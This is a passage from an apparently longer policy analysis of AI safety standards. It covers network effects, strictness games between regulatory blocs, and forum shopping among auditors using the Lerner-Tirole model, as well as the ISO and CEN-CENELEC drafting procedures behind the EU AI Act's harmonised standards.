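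The game shows how this happens when there is a third bloc. Suppose each bloc gets 1.5 for every other bloc that shares its standard. If all three keep their own standards, each gets 4. If all three use A's, A gets 7 and the others get 5 each, so everyone gains. But if B moves to A's standard while C stays put, B gets only 3.5. No bloc wants to move first, even though a common standard would be stable once all three adopted it. Simcoe and Watson's own three-player version makes moving first even less attractive, because there the gain arises only when everyone matches.

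American railways had at least 23 different track gauges in the 1860s. New lines often copied their neighbours, so the incompatibilities were concentrated at the borders between regions, where workers had to move freight from one train to another. By the 1880s two main gauges remained, one of them mostly in the South. In May and June 1886 Southern railways converted about 13,000 miles of track to a gauge compatible with the Northern network. A cartel of Southern freight carriers organised the change. Lines in the deep South had little to gain, since they seldom exchanged traffic at the border, and the cartel had to convince them that all their neighbours would convert too.

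Companies subject to AI rules also differ in how much they would gain from a common standard. A developer selling in Europe, Japan and the United States constantly has to deal with differences between regimes. A French firm selling scheduling software to French hospitals does not, and a new common standard could cost it money. Exporters are therefore likely to be the strongest supporters of a common standard, but no organisation has the kind of power over governments that the cartel had over its members.

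Simcoe and Watson think complete tipping to one standard is rare in practice, but as of 2019 they knew of no systematic measurement of how often markets with network effects settle on one. Their cases are illustrations, and they don't claim that splintering is the usual outcome. Their view is still a useful warning against assuming that such markets normally tip completely.

### Two blocs deciding how strict to be

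Choosing how strict to make a standard is a different kind of game. Suppose a strict rule lowers the adopting bloc's payoff by 3 and raises each bloc's payoff by 2, because some of the harm it prevents would have crossed the border. If both blocs are strict, each gains 2 from each rule and loses 3 from adopting its own, for a net gain of 1.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
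| **A is lax** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B is strict, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being lax and −1 by being strict. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up lax and get 0, although each would get 1 if both were strict. With more blocs, each loses more when all are lax, but the incentive to be lax remains. If ten blocs were all strict, each would get 17, but any one of them could get 18 by relaxing its rule.

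Agreeing on common terms and test methods is mostly a coordination problem, because blocs gain from sharing them and seldom have much at stake in a particular definition. Once they share a vocabulary, they have little reason to abandon it. Choosing whose document becomes the template is a bargaining problem, since each side wants the common text to be its own. Keeping standards strict is a free-rider problem, because even after two blocs agree to be strict, each has a reason to cheat.

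The result depends on who benefits from strict rules. If a strict rule gave its adopter 4 instead of 2, the adopter would gain whatever anyone else did. Rules for hiring tools may work this way, but rules against helping people build biological weapons do not, because each country's share of the benefit is small relative to the cost.

Blocs can also escape the trap if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they review their rules every year, and each will stay strict only as long as the other does. If both stay strict, each gains 1 a year. A bloc that relaxes gains 2 in the first year and 0 afterwards. A bloc that values next year at least half as much as this year therefore has no reason to relax. But each has to know whether the other is still strict, which is difficult without comparable tests. Agreeing on test methods could make an agreement on strictness easier to keep.

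Another option is to link strictness to something both sides want. Suppose the blocs accept each other's certificates only if their rules match, and this is worth g to each. A bloc that stays strict alongside a strict partner then gets 1 + g, while one that relaxes alone gets 2, so staying strict is better if g is more than 1. However, two lax blocs also have matching rules and get g, so they could remain lax. A large enough g makes a strict agreement stable, but the blocs still need a way to reach it.

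### Four paths to compatibility

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares the main ways an industry can make its products work together. Firms can compete in the market, negotiate in a committee, follow someone powerful enough to impose a standard, or keep their own standards and use converters.

A market contest between standards can be quick, because each sponsor wants early adopters. But it leaves the losing side's customers with equipment that nobody supports, and cautious buyers may wait until they know who has won. A committee is more likely to reach a common standard and may choose a better one, since its members examine the proposals in detail. However, consensus rules let participants block what they dislike, and disagreements over valuable technology can last for years. Committees sometimes get around this by standardising only the parts members can agree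 on.

A dominant firm, a large customer or a government can break such a deadlock by imposing a standard. The quality of the result depends heavily on who decides. Farrell and Simcoe warn that governments may lack technical expertise, be swayed by the industry, or lock everyone into the standard they support.

Converters let each side keep its own system without agreeing on a common one, and whoever benefits from a connection can pay for it. But something may get lost in conversion, and a common standard is usually better for heavily used connections. Users can also adopt several systems at once, as a shop does when it accepts several payment cards. Companies do much the same when they hold one AI certificate for customers and prepare separate documents for a regulator.

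AI safety standards are following all four paths to compatibility that Farrell and Simcoe describe. Developers copy each other's practices, committees negotiate international and European texts, regulators in Brussels and Beijing give legal weight to the standards they prefer, and crosswalks (tables matching one standard's requirements to another's) serve as converters. Farrell and Simcoe see some promise in combining the paths, since a committee can settle a market contest and a powerful outsider can speed up a slow committee. But they found little systematic evidence on how well the paths work, alone or together.

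Their analysis also concerns compatibility standards, which by their estimate made up only about 43 per cent of American National Standards. Much of the rest covered safety and performance measurement. They expect several standards to coexist, each suited to its own use, when network effects are weak compared with the demand for variety. They cite the many digital image formats, which balance image quality and compression differently and suit different devices.

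### Would one AI safety standard take over?

The claim that one standard will win depends on several conditions, including whether companies gain when others use the same standard. They gain to some extent, because shared standards give them more auditors to choose from, let customers compare test results, and may reduce the number of compliance files they maintain. But an AI model still works when other companies follow different safety standards, so AI safety standards lack the strongest kind of network effect, in which a product is useless without other users.

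The gain also has to be large, which is hard to establish because the case for common standards usually rests on duplicated costs that nobody has estimated. The OECD's Sara Rendtorff-Smith, for example, named the costs but gave no figures. The saving would be less than the full cost of complying with a second regime. If one compliance file costs a company 100 and four-fifths of it can be reused for a second regime, a single standard would save only 20. Companies that sell in only one bloc would save nothing.

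Gross (2016), as reported by Simcoe and Watson, estimates that in a competitive market the 1886 railway conversion to a common gauge would have cut prices by 10 per cent on average and raised traffic by 9 per cent. In practice, a cartel kept prices from changing much. Incompatible gauges physically stopped freight, so the duplicate paperwork caused by differing AI standards probably has a much smaller effect on prices.

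Katz and Shapiro assume that each new user adds less to a network than the one before. A standard used only in the European Union already has a very large market, which may be enough to support a full range of auditors and advisers, so merging it with another large regime might add little for most of its users. A small country has more to gain from joining a large regime, since its own market may support only a handful of auditors. Network effects could therefore reduce the number of regimes but still leave more than one.

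The European Commission requested its own management-system standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 had a head start. This is some evidence that a regulator can value a text that fits its own law more than one that matches the international standard. The Commission had legal reasons for its request, so this case doesn't show that the gain from matching is always small, but laws differ between most blocs and the same reasons will often apply.

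Lock-in also requires high switching costs. A company that adopts a management-system standard has to train staff, organise records and hire auditors, and repeating this under another standard is expensive. Changing the wording of a definition is cheaper, unless it is written into law. High switching costs preserve whatever standards are already widespread, whether that is one clear leader or several rivals. Europe's EN 18286 became applicable only in October 2026, so most companies have had little time to build their procedures around it, and aligning it with its international counterpart would be easier now than in ten years.

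Finally, converters have to be expensive or work poorly, since otherwise companies can get most of the benefits of a common standard without adopting one. Converters for paperwork look fairly cheap, because a table can show which documents satisfy both regimes and a company can prepare the rest separately. Simcoe and Watson point out that good converters can even prolong incompatibility by making it easier to live with.

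Evaluations of frontier models are harder to convert than ordinary records because no table can translate one government's test into another's. Tests that require experts in biology or cybersecurity are also expensive to repeat. Sharing these evaluations is therefore more useful than sharing ordinary records, but governments also distrust foreign results more.

Under these conditions, network effects alone are unlikely to produce a single worldwide rulebook. They are more likely to produce common definitions and test methods, which are easier for each bloc to adopt. Blocs may gain a lot from a common method for high-stakes evaluations and still need a formal agreement before they trust each other's results.

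### How quickly AI tests wear out

Lock-in takes time, and AI tests often don't last long. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for testing how well models write code, and the leading developers soon reported their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

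OpenAI gave up on a popular standard it had created after about 18 months of use. A developer that changes benchmarks has to set up new software and run its models again. It also loses some ability to compare new results with old ones, especially if older models are no longer available. This is a much smaller obstacle than retraining a workforce to use a new keyboard, a skill that took typists in the Navy study 83 hours of practice to relearn.

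Popularity can also make a test worse. When many people publish, discuss and practise on the same questions, the questions are more likely to end up in training data, which makes high scores weaker evidence of what a model can do. Each new user makes results easier to compare but may shorten the test's useful life, partly reversing the usual network effect. Keeping the questions secret slows this down but makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

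SWE-bench Verified measures a capability, so it is an imperfect guide to how long safety tests will last. A refusal test with a large bank of private questions might last longer, but safety tests also need replacing when models learn the answers or gain abilities the tests were not meant to measure. A standard's rules for choosing questions, reporting scores, protecting test data and deciding when to retire a test can last even as the questions change. Companies and auditors can build habits around these rules, so lock-in is more likely in the rules than in any individual benchmark.

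If a law names a particular benchmark, companies may have to keep reporting scores on it after researchers have stopped trusting it, and replacing it may require a new vote or more committee work. A law can avoid this by requiring a suitable evaluation and letting a technical body update the method. That body has considerable power over what the law demands in practice, so companies and governments have a strong interest in which body is chosen.

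## Forum shopping among standards bodies

Forum shopping means choosing, from several bodies that can write a rule or issue a certificate, the one most likely to give the result you want. The term comes from the courts, where a plaintiff who could sue in several places picks the one with the most sympathetic judges.

A company is forum shopping if it needs an outside certificate to sell a hiring tool to banks and chooses an auditor with a reputation for passing everyone. It changes who evaluates the tool, but not the tool or its customers. Regulatory arbitrage means moving the activity itself, for example by training the model in a country that requires no tests. Lobbying inside a standards body means trying to change the rule, for example by sending engineers to the committee to argue for an easier test.

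Arbitrage, lobbying and forum shopping call for different remedies. A country can limit arbitrage by applying its rules to everything sold there, wherever the developer built it. It can limit lobbying by changing who may join a standards committee and how the members vote. Neither step stops forum shopping, because a lenient auditor can apply a strict standard loosely.

Companies sometimes prefer a stricter reviewer, though. A little-known start-up might pay extra for an auditor known to be strict, because customers wouldn't trust any other.

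### The Lerner-Tirole model

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, work out when a strict judge is worth having. Their model has a sponsor, meaning anyone who owns or promotes a product or idea and needs to persuade others to adopt it. It runs in three steps:

1. The sponsor picks a certifier. Some certifiers care mostly about users and others sympathise more with sponsors, and everyone knows which is which.
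2. The certifier studies the product and either endorses it or doesn't. It may ask for changes first.
3. Users see the certifier's opinion and decide whether to adopt the product.

In a follow-up paper, *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) write the users' benefit as the sum of the product's known strength (a), its hidden quality (q), and the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users (c), such as free use of its patents. Neither the users nor the sponsor can observe q.

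The certifier endorses the product if a + q + c + απ is at least zero, where a + q + c is the net benefit to users, π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives that profit. A certifier with an α of 0 considers only users. If α is 0.5 and the sponsor stands to earn 4, the certifier will endorse a product that leaves users as much as 2 worse off.

Users know this, so they estimate how much they benefit on average from products the certifier endorses, given its sympathies, and adopt if that average is at least zero. A tougher certifier endorses less often, but its endorsement is more convincing. For given terms, the sponsor does best with the friendliest certifier that users still believe, because they would ignore an endorsement from a friendlier one. Choosing a stricter certifier would risk a refusal and gain the sponsor nothing, since users were already willing to adopt.

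### A worked example

This example leaves out the model's concessions and uses invented numbers. Let s be the users' benefit from a product. Before the certifier studies it, everyone knows only that s is equally likely to fall anywhere between −6 and 2. Users would lose 2 on average, so they won't adopt the product without an endorsement. A certifier of leniency b endorses it if s is at least −b.

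| Leniency b | Chance of endorsement | Users' average benefit if endorsed | Do users adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | Yes, just |
| 3 | 5/8 | −0.5 | No |

The sponsor picks b = 2, which doubles its chance of endorsement from 1/4 to 1/2. This makes users worse off, because an endorsement from the strictest certifier in the table would have implied an expected benefit of 1, while the one they get implies an expected benefit of 0.

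Now suppose the product is stronger, so that s falls anywhere between −4 and 4. An endorsement is credible if the certifier's leniency, b, is at most 4, and a certifier with b = 4 endorses every such product. Stronger products can use more lenient certifiers, so an easy certificate isn't in itself a sign of a bad product.

The sponsor of the weaker product can get the same result by making concessions. Suppose a concession adds 2 to the users' benefit and lowers the sponsor's profit on an endorsed product from 10 to 8. Then s ranges from −4 to 4, endorsement becomes certain, and the sponsor's expected profit rises from 5 to 8. In the full model, sponsors of weaker products therefore choose tougher certifiers and also make larger concessions.

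Lerner and Tirole are not very worried about forum shopping. They find that regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation lowers welfare for attractive ones. The example shows how shopping can be harmless. If the sponsor earns 2 from an adopted product, adoption produces a total gain whenever s is above −2, and the certifier with b = 2 uses exactly that threshold. A regulator who insisted on b = 0 would block products that help the sponsor more than they hurt the users.

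### Testing the model on real standards bodies

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on 59 standards bodies, nearly all of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. They coded the rules in force in October 2002, using bylaws, websites, a survey and interviews.

They gave each body a point for each of four signs that it was friendly to sponsors: it was a special interest group, it had only companies as members, it decided by simple majority, and it was founded after 1995. Special interest groups often admit only patent holders and market the standard as well as approving it. The founding date counted on the view that younger bodies lack the traditions that slowed pro-sponsor changes elsewhere. A separate score measured the concessions each body demanded, based on whether sponsors had to license their patents free or on "reasonable" terms and whether they had to accept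 binding settlement of disputes.

Friendlier standards bodies demanded fewer concessions (the correlation between the two scores was −0.53). Bodies that required free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The relationship held after controlling for the type of technology.

Chiao and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger where there were many rival bodies, which fits a model in which sponsors have plenty to choose from. Market power is an alternative explanation, since a body with no competitors could both favour users and make heavy demands on sponsors, but then the pattern should be strongest where bodies are scarce.

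Their other main finding is that bodies in mature technical fields are friendlier to sponsors, scoring 1.7 on average against 1.1 elsewhere. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred. They present this as support for the prediction that stronger standards go to friendlier certifiers. They use maturity as a proxy for quality, on the grounds that most of the uncertainties in an older field have been resolved. The proxy is loose, because an old field can still be full of mediocre standards.

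The study compares the bodies' rules and doesn't follow individual sponsors' choices, so its evidence is consistent with forum shopping but doesn't show it directly. The concessions it counts are about patents, and a sponsor that gives up royalties benefits users without making the product safer.

### Why AI safety is a harder case

In the model, the people who decide whether to adopt a product are the ones who gain or lose from it. But a bank's hiring tool can also harm applicants by wrongly rejecting them. If outsiders in the worked example lose 3 whenever users adopt the weaker product, users still accept the certifier with b = 2, because they don't bear this cost. The expected harm to outsiders is 0.75 with the strict certifier and 1.5 with the lenient one. Counting the sponsor's profit of 2, gains and losses cancel out under the strict certifier, but there is a net loss of 0.5 under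 the lenient one. A regulator would now do good by insisting on the strict certifier, so Lerner and Tirole's relaxed conclusion doesn't hold here.

The users in the model also know how lenient each certifier is. If they instead believe a certifier has b = 0 when it really endorses everything, they adopt and lose 2 on average. If they find they can't tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, they have reason to distrust all of them, and a careful certifier can no longer charge for its care. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, raises the same concern that firms doing the work properly will lose business to firms that don't.

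Users have little basis for judging AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House's accord with AI developers calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from a rule about qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Government testing isn't always easier to judge. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish the model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework is difficult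 to pass.

In the model, the sponsor knows no more about hidden quality than anyone else. But AI developers usually test their own systems before an outsider does, so they may already know the weaknesses. A developer that does has a reason to seek an auditor who won't look there, or to hire a good auditor and agree on a narrow scope. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a broader endorsement.

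*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, shows how much an audit's scope can matter. It sets out four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, relies heavily on what company staff say, and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch a company that selects its most favourable test results. Either audit could find no serious problem, so a developer that wants an easy result can choose the lowest level without needing a dishonest auditor.

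The model also assumes that certifiers of every degree of leniency are available, but few people have the expertise to audit a frontier model. Chiao and colleagues show that when certifiers are scarce, the link between friendliness and concessions can reverse. A friendly certifier then has to demand a lot from the sponsor to be believed, and a strict one may ask for less to win business. Scarcity could limit shopping, since a developer may not find a certifier with the right degree of leniency. It also makes each auditor more dependent on each client.

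### Who chooses and pays the auditors

In the model, a certifier's sympathies are fixed before the sponsor arrives, but a sponsor that pays the certifier can change them. An auditor that starts at b = 0 may drift towards b = 2 if it expects to lose next year's contract by refusing certification. This can happen without a bribe, and the auditor may not notice it.

According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), organisations paid by the audited firm carry out most third-party audits of algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, audits of frontier models were voluntary and only a few developers took part extensively. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, and most had the same access to the model as an ordinary customer. They usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts,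 and some developers' published safety reports didn't name the evaluators they had used.

Evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for money. An auditor who loses one client can find others, but an evaluator whose reputation rests on early access to the leading models can't replace the few companies that grant it. Even a non-profit that takes no fees from developers has this problem.

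None of this proves that evaluators are lenient with developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that pre-release tests by the UK and US government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. But developers don't pay those institutes, so their work is weak evidence of how an auditor paid by developers would act.

AEF-1, a standard for organisations that evaluate frontier AI, already bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports these rules but argues that they are not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. It recommends standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

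Financial auditing has a rule of thumb that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. Six companies have pledged under the White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though the pledge is voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor that worked only for these six, on equal terms, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15 per cent and more than ten to get below 10. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit because most of its income comes from other work, but a specialist in AI safety could not.

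Some American lawmakers want to give private certifiers a formal role. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes schemes in which a government sets safety goals and licenses "independent verification organisations" to check developers against them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. A California bill to give certified developers some protection from lawsuits failed, but Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five certifiers. Under these schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them.

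Supporters of private certification argue that private certifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do and can update their methods faster. They also expect competition to keep certifiers honest. The Lerner-Tirole model gives this some support, but only if users can see how strict each certifier is and bear the consequences of trusting a bad one. Otherwise, certifiers compete to please developers. Licensing helps because a government can refuse to approve the most lenient certifiers. Developers can still shop among the rest, so the result depends on how strict the most lenient licensed certifier is.

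Reformers have proposed several ways to break the link between choosing an assessor and paying it. AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance, since an insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay the resulting claims. That should work best for harms frequent enough to price and small enough for an insurer to cover. It gives weaker protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, because the insurer can lose no more than it has.

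Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Philanthropy has helped fund the assessments so far, but it is unpredictable and too small. With pooled money, no evaluator would be paid by the company it was testing. Pooling wouldn't settle who assigns evaluators to companies, and if the contributors made the assignments together, they might still avoid the most troublesome evaluators. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own consortium, would gather the founding members and supply the first money.

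Developers can also skip outside assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how the Forum's members use such assessments "where appropriate". A developer may have good reasons to keep outsiders away from a sensitive test, but if it decides when an audit is appropriate, it can avoid a strict auditor without having to find a lenient one.

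### Governments as forum shoppers

Governments shop for forums too, though often for different reasons. In trade, a government with a complaint can often choose between the World Trade Organization and a regional agreement, or decide not to file at all. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) argues that this choice depends both on where the government is most likely to win and on where the precedent will be useful. A country may prefer a regional ruling that affects only a few of its trading partners to a global one that would affect its trade everywhere.

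A government can settle an AI standard with a few allies or in ISO. A standard agreed among allies can be more demanding, and it won't constrain the government's dealings with other countries. An ISO standard reaches more countries, but others will cite it against the government when it wants to do something different at home.

Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, finds that lobby groups and governments on both sides of a negotiation try to choose the rules that favour their preferred outcome. Governments tend to settle easier trade issues bilaterally and take the hardest to the WTO, because its members have restricted the use of coercion outside it. No AI institution has comparable power over its members, so nothing pushes the hardest questions, such as limits on dangerous capabilities, into a common forum.

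The legal scholar Helfer (2009), in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*, uses the term "regime shifting" for a longer campaign in which governments and other groups move rule-making from one international regime to another in order to change the rules. He treats intellectual property as an important example. Many developing countries were unhappy with the worldwide minimum rules on patents and copyright that the TRIPS agreement set. They and their allies took the issue to bodies concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates were closer to their interests. There they questioned the existing rules and developed new principles, some in treaties and some in non-binding declarations.

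A company shopping for a certificate usually needs one favourable decision quickly, while a government that shifts regimes may be willing to wait years. The government may not need the new forum to overrule the old one, because a rival set of principles is enough to make the original rules look open to challenge.

The European Commission's handling of AI management systems is a documented case of a government moving an issue between forums. In May 2023, while ISO and IEC were still preparing ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for a separate European standard because it judged the international one a poor fit for the AI Act. This moved the issue from a worldwide committee with an American secretariat to a European one working from the Commission's own request. Like the countries Helfer describes, the Commission chose a forum whose mandate was closer to its goals.

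The EU's decision to write its own standard alongside ISO's probably made the rules stricter for companies that sell in Europe, so it doesn't look like shopping for leniency. The AI Act's definition of risk covers harm to people outside the organization that ISO's definition can miss, and the European standard carries legal weight in the EU that the international one lacks. But companies now face a second standard, which shows that forum shopping by governments can increase fragmentation without reducing safety.

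Governments can also create a new venue, as China has with the World AI Cooperation Organization, or change the mandate of an existing one. The government institutes' network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, and according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) it now concentrates on the science behind evaluations. Changing a body's mandate from within can affect the rules as much as leaving it, and is easier to miss because no one has to announce a departure.

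### How to tell whether shopping lowers strictness

Comparing pass rates alone could easily give the wrong idea of how lenient a certifier is, because one that passes nearly everyone may have clients with better products. In the worked example, the stronger product goes to a very lenient certifier and passes every time, and the weaker one goes to a stricter certifier and passes half the time.

A better test would give each system to two auditors, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by someone else, with the same access and the same standard. If the chosen auditors passed 90 systems out of 100 and the assigned ones passed 70, differences in competence could explain part of the gap, so researchers would also need to check whether the chosen auditors missed problems or found and excused them. If the two groups agreed on nearly every system, the worry about who pays the auditors would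 look exaggerated.

If developers tend to change auditors after a bad report, and the new auditor tends to pass much the same system, that would be strong evidence of shopping for leniency. The evidence would be weaker if the developer had fixed the problem in between, so researchers would need to know what had changed in the model. They would also need records of audits that ended before a report came out, since a developer can drop an auditor as soon as the early findings look bad.

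If systems passed by developer-chosen auditors later caused more harm than similar systems passed by assigned auditors, forum shopping would be the likely explanation. But serious incidents are rare and only a handful of companies build frontier models, so collecting enough cases could take many years. Researchers would get an answer sooner by studying hiring tools and other common products.

When a government moves an issue to a new forum, researchers could compare the rules before and after the move. They could check whether the new text lowers a pass mark, drops a required test, or replaces a binding duty with a recommendation, and whether the country's companies had asked for the change. If the new forum uses different vocabulary but its tests are equally demanding, the move has created extra work without making the rules less strict.

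Outsiders can't currently see most of the evidence about companies because the contracts are confidential and some auditors go unnamed. If a public register listed the auditor, scope, fee and result of every audit a developer commissioned, including unfinished ones, outsiders could look for developers switching auditors. Customers could also learn more about how lenient each auditor is, and in the Lerner-Tirole model that knowledge keeps certifiers credible.

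## Formal standards bodies

Auditors of AI management systems usually check companies against a text from a formal standards body, an organisation that states recognise or that consists of national members, such as ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC. These bodies are slow and can't make anyone follow their standards. Simcoe (2013) explains in *Governing the Anti-commons* that companies still take the standards seriously mostly because of the procedure behind them. ANSI, for example, accredits only organisations that let anyone take part, balance the interests involved, hear appeals and decide by consensus, which it defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". Small consortia get their credibility from the large firms that join them, and the groups behind the Internet's technical standards got theirs from past success.

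### From proposal to vote

At ISO and IEC, a national member or a committee proposes a standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start work. A working group of experts nominated by the national members writes a draft, then revises it in response to the committee's comments, often several times. At the enquiry stage, each national member collects comments at home and casts one vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 members vote, all of them participating, and 8 vote no, the draft fails with 73 per cent support. The drafters therefore have good reason to accommodate a minority before the vote. A second vote on the final text may follow.

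CEN and CENELEC follow much the same procedure, which they described in an annex to the European Commission's February 2026 letter to the European Ombudsman. The working group finishes its draft, the national members open it to comments from all interested parties and then hold a formal vote, and the two organisations ratify the result.

ISO differs from CEN and CENELEC mainly in what members must do with a published standard. ISO's members may adopt an international standard or ignore it, but CEN and CENELEC's members must adopt every European standard unchanged as a national standard. Those members come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The British standards body therefore has to publish a quality management standard written for an EU law that does not apply in Britain. British firms can ignore it unless they sell in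 the EU, but the text is the same in all 34 countries.

### Why consensus takes so long

Farrell and Saloner's *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988) compares a committee with a market in which each firm can irrevocably commit to its own design and hope that the other follows. In the market, if one firm moves first, the other follows and the industry has a standard, but if both move at once, the industry ends up with two. In a committee, the firms talk before either commits, so if they disagree, they can meet again.

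As an invented example, suppose each side has an 80 per cent chance of holding out for its own design in every round. In the market, both commit at once 64 per cent of the time, only one commits 32 per cent of the time, and neither commits 4 per cent of the time, in which case they try again. They end up with two incompatible designs two-thirds of the time. In the committee, they always agree eventually, but need almost three meetings on average, or more than five if each side holds out 90 per cent of the time.

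Farrell and Saloner find that the committee does better overall, even after accounting for delay. A hybrid does better still. The firms negotiate, but either can break off and commit alone, which may end a deadlock. These results assume that both sides want a common standard and disagree only about which one. A committee is less likely to succeed if some members would rather have no standard.

Members of a standards body hold out longer when more money is at stake. Simcoe tested this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. Between 1993 and 2003, as the Internet became commercial, the median time from first draft to finished specification rose from about seven months to about fifteen. The task force also publishes documents that are not standards, which Simcoe used for comparison. Commercial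 participation slowed the drafts meant to become standards more than it slowed the others, so he attributes much of the delay to conflict over who would benefit.

Committees writing AI safety standards rarely fight over patents, but companies still have plenty to argue about because a harmonised standard can determine how much they must spend to comply with the law. The field also changes while standards are being drafted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) reports that security researchers published detailed lists of attacks on AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) after the drafting cycle for the European cybersecurity standard. As of January 2026, the drafts did not yet reflect those findings.

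### One country, one voice

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that ISO and IEC procedures favour countries whose standards system is a hierarchy with one national body at the top, as in Germany. Such a body hears about proposals early, informs domestic firms, settles their disagreements at home and presents a single position. The American system has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which ANSI coordinates but does not control. American firms may therefore learn of an international proposal late, or send experts who contradict each other, and so have less influence than the size of the US economy would suggest.

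Büthe and Mattli's argument is about product standards in general, and it fits AI imperfectly. ANSI runs the secretariat of ISO and IEC's AI committee, so Americans with a stake in the standards at least learn about proposals early, but running the secretariat brings no extra votes. Several Chinese committees compete over AI standards at home, while China has only one national member in ISO. By Büthe and Mattli's reasoning, China's influence should depend on whether that member can settle the disagreements before an international meeting.

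Influence over an ISO standard also matters less to a country whose companies can safely ignore the standard. Losing an ISO vote does little harm to American developers if they prefer their own practices and the law doesn't require anything else.

### The European timetable

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for it by April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts from the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. JTC 21 missed the April deadline.

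In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with an updated one. The committee's secretariat told EU governments that the new deadline was August 2026, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). (The European Parliament briefing gives August 2025, probably by mistake, since that would have allowed only two months.) The slides attribute the delay to the subject's novelty and complexity, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. The last of these results partly from the committee's openness to newcomers, who need training.

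In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the members would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any remaining comments in the next version of the standard.

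Cutting the procedure short saves months, and the enquiry stays open to everyone. But if a consumer group finds a serious fault during the enquiry, the fault can stay in the published standard until the revision. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Formal bodies get their credibility mainly from their procedure, so shortening it weakens that credibility even when the text turns out well.

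The quality management standard, EN 18286, went through the full procedure. Its enquiry ended in January 2026, the formal vote closed on 11 June, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, 38 months after the first request and 15 months after the first deadline. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so it already carries a presumption of conformity.

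The presumption is narrow. CEN-CENELEC links EN 18286 mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A company that sells a hiring tool can rely on the standard for that duty, but it must show by other means that its training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity meet the Act's requirements. The standards for those requirements were still under development in October 2026.

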